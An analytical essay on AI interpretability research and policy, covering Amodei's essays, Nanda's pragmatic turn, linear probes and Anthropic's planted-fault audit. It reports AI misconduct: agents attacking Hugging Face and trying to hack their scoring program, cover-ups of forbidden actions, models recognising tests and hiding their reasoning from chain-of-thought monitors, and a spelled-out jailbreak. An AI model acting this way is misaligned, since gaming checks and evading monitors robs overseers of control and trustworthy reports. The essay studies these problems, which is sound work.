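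The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, which published its report on 2 February 2024, ended up closer to Andreessen Horowitz on policy. It thought the British government had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety, and it warned of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture (SCL, *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs*, 2024). In a later debate, its chair, Tina Stowell, urged the government to avoid policies that "limit open source AI development" (Computer Weekly, *Conservative peer urges government not to limit open source AI*).

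The firm wanted these conclusions, but they are poor evidence that the claim about black boxes persuaded anyone. A committee can worry about regulatory capture, or want small companies to be able to build on open models, and still believe that nobody understands how the models work. The Lords may have heard the same arguments from many other witnesses. The clearest harm is that the record of evidence still contains a false statement about the state of the science.

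### Did the laboratories mislead the investors?

Casper, whose work on audits the open-model advocates had quoted, thought the laboratories were partly responsible for the misconception. In May 2024, after Anthropic published the features it had found in Claude 3 Sonnet, he criticised how its researchers presented their results and cited the Andreessen Horowitz claim as an example of what such presentation could lead to. When people in government believe that interpretability is solved, or certain to be, he wrote, "we have to ask where this misconception came from". He expected that claims such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models" had contributed to it.

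Another participant called this unfair, arguing that Anthropic's researchers might have overstated how useful their work was but had never come close to saying that the problem was solved. Chris Olah, who leads them, had told The New York Times that there were "lots of other challenges ahead of us", even if the one that had seemed scariest no longer looked like a roadblock. In the paper's section on its limits, the researchers doubted that the measures they had optimised captured "the fundamental thing we care about".

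Casper replied that these points were basically fair and that Olah and his colleagues did a good job of saying what remained to be done. But he thought it somewhat reasonable to ask researchers to write defensively because others might misuse their words, though he conceded that this might take more effort than it was worth. A third participant, who agreed with the criticism of Casper, argued that the firm was telling "bald faced lies to major governments" and had not been misled by Anthropic's hype.

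The order of events weakens Casper's example. Anthropic's claim about large models appeared in May 2024, about six months after Andreessen Horowitz's letter and Casado's statement, so it cannot have misled them. Only earlier publicity could have. A hurried reader could take the title of OpenAI's May 2023 neuron project, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, for a report of success, although the researchers wrote plainly that most of the explanations scored poorly. But if the firm had been misled this way, it would probably have named the research when challenged, and as far as the public record shows, it never did.

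Casper's point is stronger as a general warning about publicity. Few legislators will read a paper's section on limitations, and some will see only its headline. The effort he asks for can also be small. For example, Anthropic's April 2024 update opens with a request that readers treat its results like those of a colleague sharing preliminary experiments at a lab meeting. Such a sentence would not have stopped a lobbyist who had no interest in the research, but it helps anyone who wants to rebut the lobbyist. Nanda could be so blunt partly because the researchers had put the limits of their work in writing.

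Nanda and Casper do not seem to disagree much about the science. They and Josh Batson of Anthropic helped write the long list of unsolved problems that Sharkey and colleagues published in January 2025, fourteen months after the letter to Biden. Its authors came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT and many other institutions.

### "Cracks open", and other headlines

Claims that someone has opened the black box have continued since 2025, though they are usually milder than the one in the letter. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, an undated article on the company's website, covers the attribution graphs that Anthropic published in March 2025. It opens by reporting that researchers are watching Claude's processes "unfold in real time". Near the end, it mentions that even short prompts "can take hours to trace and visualize".

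IBM also interviewed Emanuel Ameisen, one of the researchers who developed the method. "There's still much we can't see," he said, adding that his team regularly came across representations inside the model that were too abstract or subtle to interpret immediately. He noted that most people use Claude for work such as analysing long documents or rewriting complex code, which the tools could not yet handle. He also questioned the headline's metaphor, saying it was more accurate to call the box "confusing rather than truly closed". He meant that researchers already have access to the model's calculations but do not understand them.

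IBM has a reason to prefer the stronger version, because its article ends with links to its own products for governing AI, and a customer in a regulated industry would rather buy a system that somebody can explain. But the body of the article does include the limits, which the letter to Biden leaves out. Other coverage of the same research was more restrained. In his interview with Batson, Frazier introduced it as an effort to make the black box "a little less opaque". Amodei, whose company did the work, wrote in April 2025 that Olah had set out "to open the black box and understand all its pieces", and described this task as still under way.

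Some critics think that the industry instead exaggerates how mysterious its models are. *The Black Box Myth*, in Tech Policy Press, argues that the term "black box" refers only to the difficulty of working out the statistics by which a model links words, and accuses AI companies of building myths on it. Its example is an Anthropic experiment in which Claude handled documents from an invented drug trial. The researchers had told Claude beforehand to "act boldly in service of your values", including the public welfare, so its behaviour was less mysterious than it sounded. This is a fair point about the experiment, because the prompt can explain a good deal of such behaviour without a look inside the model, just as the training data could have explained why Google's model knew Bengali. But the prompt alone can't show why a model given those instructions takes one bold action and not another.

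The most recent exchange followed Nick Cammarata's essay on neurons in October 2026. Hindustan Times reported it under the headline "AI models may not be so opaque after all", and Head Topics wrote that the findings challenged "black box assumptions", though Cammarata had called his larger hopes for interpretability highly speculative. Unlike the Andreessen Horowitz letter, which gave critics no result to examine, Cammarata's essay named the models he had studied and described what he did, so Nanda and others could say within days which parts they doubted.

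## Amodei's argument that ignorance of AI models is urgent

Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that people cannot yet see how AI models reason and must hurry to find out. Andreessen Horowitz had argued against safety rules on the ground that people could now see this. Amodei published his essay in April 2025, by the 24th at the latest (Reece 2025). It is the fullest case that the head of an AI company has made for treating ignorance of the models as a problem in itself.

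### The case and the three proposals

Amodei begins by contrasting AI models with ordinary software. A food delivery app lets customers tip the driver because somebody programmed it to. When a model summarises a financial document, he writes, developers have "no idea, at a specific or precise level," why it chooses certain words over others or why it sometimes makes a mistake. The claim is limited to that level of detail, since developers do know other things, such as the model's design and how they trained it.

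He then argues that testing a model from outside cannot make up for this. Anthropic questions its models and watches what they do, but a deceptive model could deceive its testers. He compares such tests to asking people whether they are terrorists, which can reveal something but is obviously unreliable.

Amodei thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and that interpretability was lagging behind. He found it "basically unacceptable" for people to be totally ignorant of how such systems work. He therefore argued that researchers had to speed up interpretability and that governments could help give them time.

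Amodei wants an "MRI for AI", a check-up that would be very likely to find many kinds of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Developers would use it to diagnose a problem and then see whether the treatment is working, as doctors do with a scanner.

Amodei makes three proposals. First, he wants more people and money in interpretability research, and urges Google DeepMind and OpenAI to spend more on it. He also invites neuroscientists to join, since they can collect data from an artificial network much more easily than from a brain. Second, he wants governments to make AI companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He opposed a law requiring the tests themselves, because the technique was too undeveloped for anyone to say what the law should require. Third, he wants the United States to restrict exports of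 advanced chips to China, so that democracies have a lead of a year or two and can use part of it to get interpretability to work.

Amodei would "bet strongly" that, on its current course, interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. Anthropic's own goal was that interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. The two are compatible, because a company can set a more ambitious goal than its head would bet on, and detecting most problems in the models of 2027 may be easier than diagnosing the far more advanced ones of 2035. But nobody can tell whether most problems have been detected without knowing how many remain undiscovered. Amodei's estimate that a small model may hold a billion concepts has the same weakness, because it includes concepts nobody has found.

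### Willow bark, horses and judges

People rely on many things they do not fully understand, such as the engines and medicines that Gyges mentions. Amodei calls the ignorance about AI "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". In a footnote, he lists economies, snowflakes and human brain development among the systems that people understand in principle but not in detail, but these do not contradict him because nobody manufactures them. Medicines come closer to contradicting him because people do manufacture them.

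Josh Batson of Anthropic brought up medicines himself when he talked to Frazier and colleagues a month after the essay appeared. He said people can chew willow bark to cure a headache without knowing that it contains the compound now called aspirin, but identifying the compound let chemists make it without growing trees and develop other drugs from it. He conceded that people can get by without understanding something, but said that the more important it is, the more they want to know how it works. On this account, people can start using something before they understand it, and understanding it then makes it better and more predictable.

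Batson also compared a model to a horse that stops while someone is riding it. The rider does not know why, and the horse can only whinny. People's long experience with horses makes up for this, but developers have no such experience with a new model.

Judges are a harder case for Amodei's argument because they have real power and may not disclose their true reasons. Frazier cited studies suggesting that hungry judges give longer sentences, and Batson remarked that no judge would write that down. Batson thought models were easier to check in some ways. A court could run the same model on the same case with one fact removed and see whether the decision changed, but a judge can't unsee evidence. Or one model could summarize the facts and a second could decide the case from that summary alone, so that people could read everything that passed between them. Batson admitted that a biased first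 model might still slant the summary.

Courts cope with opaque judges through appeals, published reasons, and limits on how many cases any one judge decides. Such limits do not carry over to AI, since a developer can run one model in millions of conversations at once, with the same flaws in each. Batson mentioned that models do much better at mathematics when people ask the same question a hundred times and take the most common answer, but this works only if the errors are fairly random. If a model is right 70 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of three runs is right 78 per cent of the time (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784). If all three runs fail on the same questions, the majority is right only 70 per cent of the time. A tendency to deceive would probably be shared across runs, so a vote would not remove it.

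People can check the results of a model that sorts mail, so the comparisons are reassuring about such uses. Amodei was most worried about models that act on their own in untried situations.

### What a scan would add to testing

Six weeks before the essay appeared, Amodei made a broader claim about testing in an interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. The Singju Post's *The Future of U.S. AI Leadership with Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025) dates the interview to 11 March. According to the Council's transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said that developers do not truly know what a model can do until a million people are using it, and that however much they test it beforehand, "there's no way to be sure". He compared this to a quality inspector having to guarantee that a particular person would never behave badly in a particular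 way, and said that "people don't work that way".

A brain scan could not rule out deception either. Amodei faults outside tests for this failure but wants the scan only to have a "high probability" of finding deception. Judged by the same standard, both are imperfect detectors, and the useful question is how many deceptive models the scan would catch that the tests miss.

How much a scan adds to another detection method depends on whether the two miss the same deceptive models. If each method catches 80 per cent of them and their failures are unrelated, only 4 per cent get past both (0.2 × 0.2). If they miss the same models, 20 per cent get past both and the scan adds nothing.

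In a footnote, Amodei says developers should treat the scan as a hidden exam, because a model trained on the scan's results might learn to produce healthy-looking results without becoming safer. He also warns them not to consult the scan too often while training a single model. For example, suppose a scan misses one deceptive model in five, and a developer retrains after each failed scan without removing the deception. If each scan is an independent trial, the chance that at least one of five versions passes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent.

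He also admits that even a complete list of a model's concepts and circuits would not by itself make anyone safer. As a first step towards practical use, he describes an exercise in which one team at Anthropic planted a flaw in a model and several other teams tried to find it. More than one team succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools. He does not say how the teams would have done without them. Strad, who summarised the essay approvingly on the Effective Altruism Forum, wrote that teams found the flaw because of the tools, a stronger claim than Amodei made.

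### Alarm, calm and missing evidence

In 2025, Amodei acknowledged that nobody had solid evidence of models deceiving people or seeking power in truly real-world conditions. Researchers had seen models lie when the training was guided in somewhat artificial ways, and cheat on tests, which he considered more degenerate than dangerous. He attributed the lack of evidence partly to the models' opacity, since nobody could catch them "red-handed". That left only theoretical arguments, and he sympathised with both the people who found them compelling and those who found them laughable.

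A sceptic could object that this makes the worry impossible to disprove, because finding nothing counts as a sign of how little people can see. A probability calculation shows how much of this objection is right. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a dangerous hidden aim, and tests find nothing. For simplicity, assume the tests never raise a false alarm.

| Share of dangerous models the tests would catch | Chance of danger after a clean result |
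|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 20% | 8.2% |
| 0% | 10% |

In the first row, for example, the chance is 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.9). A clean result from a useless test leaves the chance at 10 per cent, so ignorance is not evidence that a model is dangerous. It does weaken reassurance based on clean tests. Someone who thought the tests caught 90 per cent of dangerous models and learns that they catch none must raise their estimate from 1.1 back to 10 per cent. Someone who is calm for other reasons, such as thinking that the theoretical arguments are bad, need not change their estimate.

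Ignorance of AI models is a reason to study them more. If the possible harm is great and current tests reveal little, research that would reveal more is worth funding, even for someone who thinks the danger unlikely. This is enough to justify Amodei's first proposal, because interpretability research is cheap compared with building the models. It is a weaker justification for expensive measures such as holding back a whole industry, because that decision depends on how likely the danger is, and ignorance is no basis for estimating that.

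Amodei also describes problems that opacity already causes, though they are smaller than the dangers that worry him most. He says it keeps models out of some uses, such as mortgage assessments, where the law requires lenders to explain their decisions. He adds that models predicting patterns in DNA and proteins have taught biologists less than they might have, because people often cannot make sense of the patterns.

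Amodei also thought the "smoking gun" would most likely come from interpretability itself. According to Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, one of the two developments that had changed Amodei's mind by September 2026 was the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which also tried to hack the program scoring them. People learned about this from what the agents did, without using interpretability. Amodei could answer that he had in mind different evidence, of a general intent to deceive people in order to gain power. Still, the models' opacity did not hide the trouble as well as he had feared.

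### Whether chip controls buy time

On Amodei's own dates, the extra time would not be enough. If very powerful AI could arrive in 2026 or 2027 and the democracies spent a full two-year lead on waiting, it could arrive in 2028 or 2029, but the scan he was betting on would come in 2030 at the earliest. The lead would be long enough only if AI came later or interpretability advanced faster. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he had said that models as capable as Nobel Prize winners were two, three or perhaps four years away, and that he was 70 or 80 per cent confident. A two-year delay after the latest of those dates gives 2031. He also says that each advance in interpretability makes a good outcome more likely, so a lead that was too short would still help.

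A larger difficulty is that chip controls slow Chinese developers but leave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google competing with each other as before. Someone would have to persuade these companies to use their lead to slow down. In another footnote, Amodei says he is "quite skeptical" that this is possible even within democracies, and compares it to stopping a freight train with a toe. He thinks it "just barely possible" if truly compelling evidence of danger emerges, and he expects interpretability to provide that evidence. His plan for buying time is therefore partly circular, since interpretability would have to succeed before anyone granted it the time it needed.

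None of this refutes the case for chip controls, because Amodei had other arguments for them. At the Council he defended them on national security grounds, arguing that whoever dominates AI will dominate militarily and economically. In the essay, he calls the time gained for interpretability an additional benefit of a policy he already supports. The essay is therefore unlikely to change readers' minds about the controls, whether or not they accept the security argument. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a response to a later essay by Amodei, the blogger thezvi agreed with him about the controls but thought that an "aggressively adversarial framing" of relations with China was unlikely to end well.

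### A commercial plan, stated openly

Amodei writes that Anthropic will try to use interpretability commercially, to gain "a unique advantage" in industries where customers value explanations, and that competitors who dislike this should invest in interpretability too. He had earlier told the Council on Foreign Relations that the research had no commercial value for its first four years, and that Anthropic had published all of it. Strad notes that Anthropic's first investment in another company was in Goodfire, the interpretability firm where Nick Cammarata works.

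Anthropic's plan to sell the results of interpretability research is a reason for caution about Amodei's forecasts, but not for doubting that developers are ignorant, since people with nothing to sell say the same. Readers cannot check whether the field was "on the verge of cracking interpretability in a big way", and a company that hopes to sell the results has an incentive to believe it. The policy proposals would also burden Anthropic less than other companies. It had already published a safety policy of the kind Amodei wanted the law to require, and chip controls would hold back DeepSeek, a Chinese competitor whose progress, he told the Council, worried him.

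The commercial plan could also conflict with the safety plan. If Anthropic keeps publishing its methods, its advantage will not stay unique for long. If it adjusts a product until the features inside it look right to a bank's auditors, scanning those features no longer provides an independent check. Amodei warns against this kind of adjustment in his footnote on hidden exams, though he does not apply the warning to customers.

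### What Amodei said in 2026

Amodei still describes the ignorance of AI models much as he did in 2025, but his proposals for addressing it have changed a great deal. In the 2025 essay, he called progress in AI "inexorable" and wrote that people could steer the bus but not stop it.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei wrote that the risks were now "clearly here" and that it was time for binding rules. By then, states had partly carried out his proposal of the year before, through disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois that Anthropic had supported. He now wanted independent testers to examine the largest models for four dangers, including loss of control, and the government to have the power to block a release. He compared AI to cars, airplanes and drugs, and proposed the Federal Aviation Administration as an example to follow.

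He does not mention interpretability in that essay. Without interpretability, airplanes are an awkward comparison for AI models, because engineers can explain why a wing holds. Drugs fit better, since regulators can approve them based on trial results. But a deceptive model, unlike a drug, might behave differently because it is being tested. Tests for loss of control would therefore run into the problem Amodei described in 2025. Still, regulators can demand these tests now, while they cannot yet demand a reliable scan of a model's internals.

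Three months later, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models, so that work on preventing the risks could catch up. Ball calls this "a real reversal". It did reverse Amodei's view that AI progress could not be stopped, though he had always said that strong enough evidence might make a slowdown possible. His concern about ignorance of AI remained. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports his warning that AI that helps build its successors could outpace people's ability to understand and control it.

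Amodei's first step was to give outside evaluators the same access to Anthropic's systems as its employees. This would address a lack of access that he admitted, writing of the company's long safety reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". But it would not let evaluators fully understand the models, because the employees cannot fully explain them either. Ball complains in her title that Amodei never says to whom he would explain the models if he came to understand them.

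Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported the September essay. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI. Alberto adds that some readers saw the essay as marketing ahead of Anthropic's public share sale, while others thought a slowdown was nowhere near enough. Anthropic had submitted a confidential draft of its paperwork for a share sale, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

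In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei wrote that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully they train it, "how well we can look inside it", and whether developers who see warning signs will hold the model back, by choice or under compulsion. Interpretability is one of three factors here, whereas he had devoted a whole essay to it in 2025.

He also claimed that the right choices could make the risks "very small". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objected that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO's Technological Adolescence* had raised a similar doubt about his January 2026 essay. It reported that he called doom a "measurable probability" that people could manage through interpretability, and asked whether such language was humility or a way of playing down the danger.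 Nobody has a method for measuring that probability. Amodei wrote in 2025 that developers "cannot meaningfully predict" unintended harmful behaviour. If that is still true, they cannot know that careful work has made the risk very small.

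## How much understanding is needed to catch a dangerous model

Amodei wants a scan that would probably find a deceptive model, but it is not obvious how much of a model people would have to understand to build such a scan. A doctor can find a broken leg on an X-ray without knowing how bone cells divide. Batson told Frazier and colleagues that solving interpretability is like solving biology, meaning that the subject can be useful before it is finished. He would rather answer particular questions. For example, if a panel of AI judges made a ruling, he would want to know which parts of the evidence led to it and where in training the tendency behind it came from. He expected "some traction" on such questions within a year or two, or by about May 2027.

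Understanding a model for a purpose means knowing enough about it to do one stated thing, such as finding a particular fault. A full account would explain everything the model does. Sharkey and colleagues proposed judging understanding by what a person can do with it, and their test allows for understanding limited to one purpose.

### Finding a fault and ruling one out

Batson describes a jailbreak that his team could explain without knowing what most of the model does. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to trick a model into answering a request it should refuse. This one asked Claude to join the first letters of some innocent words, which spelled "bomb", and to explain how to make one. Claude began to answer. The team found that the concept of a bomb had not been active beforehand, because only the last layer of neurons had put the letters together. As Claude went on writing, the features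 that respond to harmful requests grew stronger until they outweighed its tendency to continue, and it stopped. Batson added that Anthropic trains its models on examples of stopping mid-sentence.

Finding a hidden aim in a model might also take little understanding, because researchers need to find it only once. Showing that a model has no hidden aim is much harder, because they have to rule it out everywhere in the model. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind told 80,000 Hours that researchers will never understand enough to do this, because too much of the model will remain unexplained and the deception could be in that part.

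### Nanda gives up on full understanding

Nanda had once hoped that researchers might come to understand everything important in a model. When he entered the field, four or five years before the 2025 interview, people told him that nobody could make sense of neural networks. Chris Olah's work on image models, and Nanda's own discovery of how a small network does clock arithmetic, suggested to him that this might be possible. He thought the chance was low but worth taking. By 2025 he had concluded that this idea "hasn't really panned out".

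In May 2025, soon after Amodei's essay, Neel Nanda published *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, which he described as his personal view and not his employer's. He wrote that current research would not produce highly reliable ways to check superintelligent systems "with interpretability or otherwise". He objected to dismissing outside tests as unreliable while presenting interpretability as the only way to catch deception. The objection applies to Amodei, who had compared such tests to asking people whether they are terrorists.

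Nanda proposes combining several imperfect safeguards. Developers could train a model to be more forthcoming, read its activations, or set up honeypots, which are situations that tempt it into revealing its intentions. Combining these safeguards helps little if they all miss the same models. Reading activations is a good candidate for inclusion because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test might still have recognisable activations when it detects one.

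He told 80,000 Hours that he had gone from seeing a low chance that interpretability would be "an incredibly big deal" to seeing a high chance that it would be a medium one, but he did not conclude that the field should shrink. He also thinks no other method can guarantee that a model is honest, just as no one can guarantee that a particular person will never betray them.

### The results behind DeepMind's turn

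Nanda's team at Google DeepMind spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said the team spent the first half of that year trying to improve mediocre measures of how well the tool reproduced a model's activations, and that he learned little from this. The team then began comparing sparse autoencoders with simpler tools on tasks that had a clear result. Sparse autoencoders were "pretty great" when researchers did not know what was going on in a model and wanted ideas, but simpler tools did better when they already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

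The linear probe is one of the simpler tools. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* calls it the "dumbest possible technique" and explains it with a three-neuron model. A researcher gives the model texts about cats and averages its activations, which come to (0.8, 0, 0.35). To check a new text, the researcher multiplies each of its activations by the corresponding average and adds the results. Activations of (0.9, 0.1, 0.3) score 0.825 and activations of (0.1, 0.9, 0) score only 0.08, so the first text is probably about cats. Real probes use far more neurons and learn from texts with and without the concept. Researchers can use a probe without knowing how the model recognises a cat or what it does next.

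Nanda and his colleagues tested probes and sparse autoencoders on jailbreaks that they had not used in training. The models often answered the harmful request even though earlier layers still represented it as harmful. The jailbreak had stopped that information from leading to a refusal, but a probe on the earlier layers could detect it. Amodei had hoped that looking inside models might let developers systematically block all jailbreaks, and this result went some way towards that without requiring an explanation of the whole model.

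The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, had read that the probes detected harmful intentions 99.9 per cent of the time. Nanda said this was technically true but would impress people more than it should. The probe detects that a request is harmful, not that the model intends harm. He also said that people had not yet had much chance to try to fool such probes.

Even an accurate probe can raise mostly false alarms when harmful requests are rare. Suppose users send a model 10 million requests a day, 100 of them harmful. A probe that catches 99.9 per cent of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the others would raise about 10,000 false alarms a day, and about one alarm in a hundred would be real. The probe would still be useful as a first filter, because a slower check could then examine about 10,000 requests instead of 10 million. Probes suit this job because they cost almost nothing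 to run. Nanda noted that a monitor that doubled the cost of running Gemini would double Google's budget for running it.

Nanda was also impressed by Anthropic's work on its 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4.5. In tests for misaligned behaviour, the model misbehaved 0 per cent of the time, because it was much better than earlier models at recognising tests. The researchers recorded its activations on a prompt saying it was in a test and on another saying it was talking to a real user. They subtracted one set from the other, then removed this difference from the model's activations during the tests. The model seemed to stop treating the situation as a test, and the researchers could again check how it behaved.

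Nanda said that the field's traditional aim of near-complete understanding had contributed nothing to this result. However, the method needs a control, because removing any strong pattern can disturb a model. Researchers would also have to remove an unrelated pattern of the same size. If only the first removal changed the model's behaviour, that would be good evidence that the model had behaved as it did because it recognised the test.

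On 1 December 2025, Nanda and seven colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that over the past year their team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to working directly on problems that matter for safety. The team now looks for "proxy tasks" that it can measure on today's models and that resemble what it will need later, such as suppressing a model's recognition that it is being tested. In his talk, Nanda said the team still allowed open-ended exploration, such as reading records of Gemini 3's training, which contained a lot of odd behaviour. But it aimed to check after two weeks whether the exploration had found something true and useful.

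One commenter under the announcement thought it nearly impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs would help, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict the effects of their theories before inventing them. This is a reasonable objection to requiring all research to be justified within weeks, but a weaker one to a single team's choice while others pursue the longer aim. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* makes the sharper criticism that researchers can improve a measured result without understanding the model better, and that they tend to put the measured result first. For example, a team could improve a probe's score for years and learn nothing about how the model works. This is fine if the probe only needs to raise an alarm, but not if someone has to decide what the alarm means.

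### Four teams and a planted fault

The exercise Amodei cited in his essay is the closest thing to a direct test of whether researchers can catch a model with a hidden aim. One team at Anthropic trained a model to aim at pleasing reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and kept this defect secret from the other teams. If a reward model tended to score long answers higher, for example, a model with this aim would pad its answers whether or not the user wanted long ones.

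According to Anthropic, four teams received the model to investigate, along with a representative part of its training data. After a period of open-ended work, the organisers told them about one of the 52 behaviours the model had learned in pursuit of its objective and asked for the root cause. The teams then knew that something was wrong and had seen a symptom of it. Someone auditing a new commercial model might have neither advantage.

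According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a review of that month's research, one team had only an ordinary customer's access to the model and failed to find the objective. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that most teams succeeded and that the winner was one of the teams with a sparse autoencoder. Its member in New York finished before his colleagues on the Pacific coast had started work, so they formed a separate team, which did less well.

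The customer-access team could see neither the model's activations nor its training data, so its failure does not show that interpretability made the difference. The winners' speed is also weak evidence. If only one of four equally good teams had used a sparse autoencoder, that team would have come first a quarter of the time by luck.

The researchers later compared eight techniques. Analysing the training data and examining the model's features worked best, though searching the data for keywords helped only if a person knew which words to look for. They also found it promising to have the model write as a different character that had the same knowledge but no inclination to keep it secret, which needed no access to the model's internals. The researchers already knew the answer when they made this comparison, so it shows which techniques can reveal traces of a fault to someone who recognises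 them, but an auditor who does not know what to look for could miss them.

The organisers had taught the model to hide its objective, which a model with an accidental fault might not do, so the exercise may have been harder than finding a real fault. But they had also created the objective partly by training on documents written for the purpose, which made the cause easier to find. In a real model, unwanted behaviour might come from many small influences spread through the training data, with no single document to explain it. The exercise is therefore good evidence that people can sometimes find a hidden objective by combining several tools, but weak evidence about how often they would succeed.

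### Anthropic changes its priorities

Anthropic, long the chief advocate of fully explaining how models work, has also changed its aim. On 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey, who had worked on circuit tracing, set out his team's new plans in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey (2026) wrote that the team had historically tried to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. Over the past year, it had moved substantially towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It was also studying models at different levels of abstraction.

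Lindsey's leading reasons are about need, whereas Nanda's main reason was that the ambitious aim had not worked. One of Lindsey's reasons is that people can monitor a model by reading its written reasoning, or chain of thought, only if the model writes down the reasoning that matters. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing that reasoning down. OpenAI likewise reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was less useful for monitoring than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey therefore wants monitors that read activations directly. The two findings show that reading a model's text is becoming a weaker safeguard, but not that reading its activations can replace it.

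Another reason is that AI systems, including Claude, have caused real trouble. Lindsey mentions cyber attacks on real people and systems, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. His team has put a lot of work into investigating such incidents, including one in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic's *Alignment* page also lists a report dated 9 October 2026 on unintended actions the company saw in its evaluations and its own use of Claude. Lindsey writes that such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted and which features of the situation drove its decision.

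Interpretability suits questions about why a model acted as it did, because a person can change one suspected cause and rerun the model. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that his team had studied a model that appeared to act to preserve itself and found that it had just been confused. Both explanations fit what the model had done, but a developer would respond to them very differently.

An active feature seldom settles a question about a model's intent. A feature for deception might be active because the model is planning to deceive, because it is reading about a fraud, or because it suspects that the user is lying. Suppressing the feature and rerunning the model would show whether it affected the action, but not why it was active. Incidents also tend to be long and involve many steps, whereas the 2025 tracing method worked on prompts of about a hundred words.

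The evidence also has to convince other people. A commenter under Nanda's post of May 2025 doubted that anyone could persuade others that a model was deceptive without evidence from its behaviour. Lindsey seems aware of this difficulty, since he lists clear public communication about the causes of misbehaviour among the things now needed. A company that wanted to withdraw a profitable product, or a regulator that wanted to force it to, would probably need more than a labelled pattern of activations. A record of what the model did would make the case more persuasive. Sometimes that record is enough on its own, as it was for the July attack on Hugging Face.

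Anthropic is also trying to make the internal evidence easier to read. Its interpretability team's page describes "natural language autoencoders", for which researchers trained Claude to translate its activations into ordinary text. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given explanation, and that the translator can invent the thoughts a monitor is looking for. This is a serious risk because people tend to trust fluent sentences, and Claude's fluent account of how it added two numbers was wrong. Researchers can reduce the risk by treating each translation as a guess and testing it with an intervention, but that takes much more time than reading the translation.

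### The case against mechanistic explanation

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and the writer Laura Hiscott argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (15 May 2025) that trying to explain AI models from the bottom up is the wrong aim. They described the models as complex systems, with countless weak connections among a huge number of parts. Scientists do not usually explain such systems from the bottom up. Meteorologists don't trace every molecule in the atmosphere, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour by counting the contribution of each neuron. People can't even explain all their own decisions, such as why they chose one parking space over the next.

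They also argue that a short explanation is unlikely to capture an advanced model. The model's weights fill a file measured in terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might take up a kilobyte, about a billionth as much. If so short an explanation captured the model, they write, someone could probably build a far simpler and more efficient model. This is a good argument against expecting a short account of a whole model, but a weaker one against a short account of one behaviour, such as the paragraph that describes how Nanda's small network adds. One person also doesn't have to hold the whole account in mind, just as doctors use biology although no biologist knows all of it.

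Their point about rare cases matters more for safety. They argue that much of a model's complexity exists to handle cases that no simple rule covers, and that any explanation short enough to grasp will leave those cases out. Dangerous behaviour often occurs in these cases, so an explanation that is right 99 per cent of the time could miss the behaviour an auditor is looking for.

Hendrycks and Hiscott support the theory with a list of disappointing results. In 2021, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most activated one neuron in the language model BERT, but the pattern disappeared when they used a different set of sentences. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding a group of neurons in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, that seemed responsible for one task. When the task's format changed slightly, those neurons explained it less well. The list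 also includes saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that seem to matter most. A 2020 paper showed that these maps barely changed when researchers set some of a model's layers to random values. Saliency maps don't describe a model's internal steps, though, so their failure is weak evidence about mechanistic interpretability.

Hendrycks and Hiscott's conclusion that returns have been "roughly nonexistent" is too strong. They do not discuss the planted-fault exercise, which had appeared about two months earlier. They also write that DeepMind announced in March 2025 that it was giving mechanistic interpretability lower priority, but the disappointing results they cite concerned sparse autoencoders, and Nanda still leads a mechanistic interpretability team at DeepMind.

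They propose working from the top down instead. Representation engineering, a method that Hendrycks helped develop, looks for patterns across many neurons that correspond to a trait such as honesty, then strengthens or weakens those patterns. They suggest that even Amodei's comparison with an MRI favours their approach, because a brain scan shows which regions are active but cannot trace a thought neuron by neuron. The results that Nanda cites largely support them. Anthropic's researchers made Claude Sonnet 4.5 stop recognising tests by removing one broad pattern, without explaining how the model used it.

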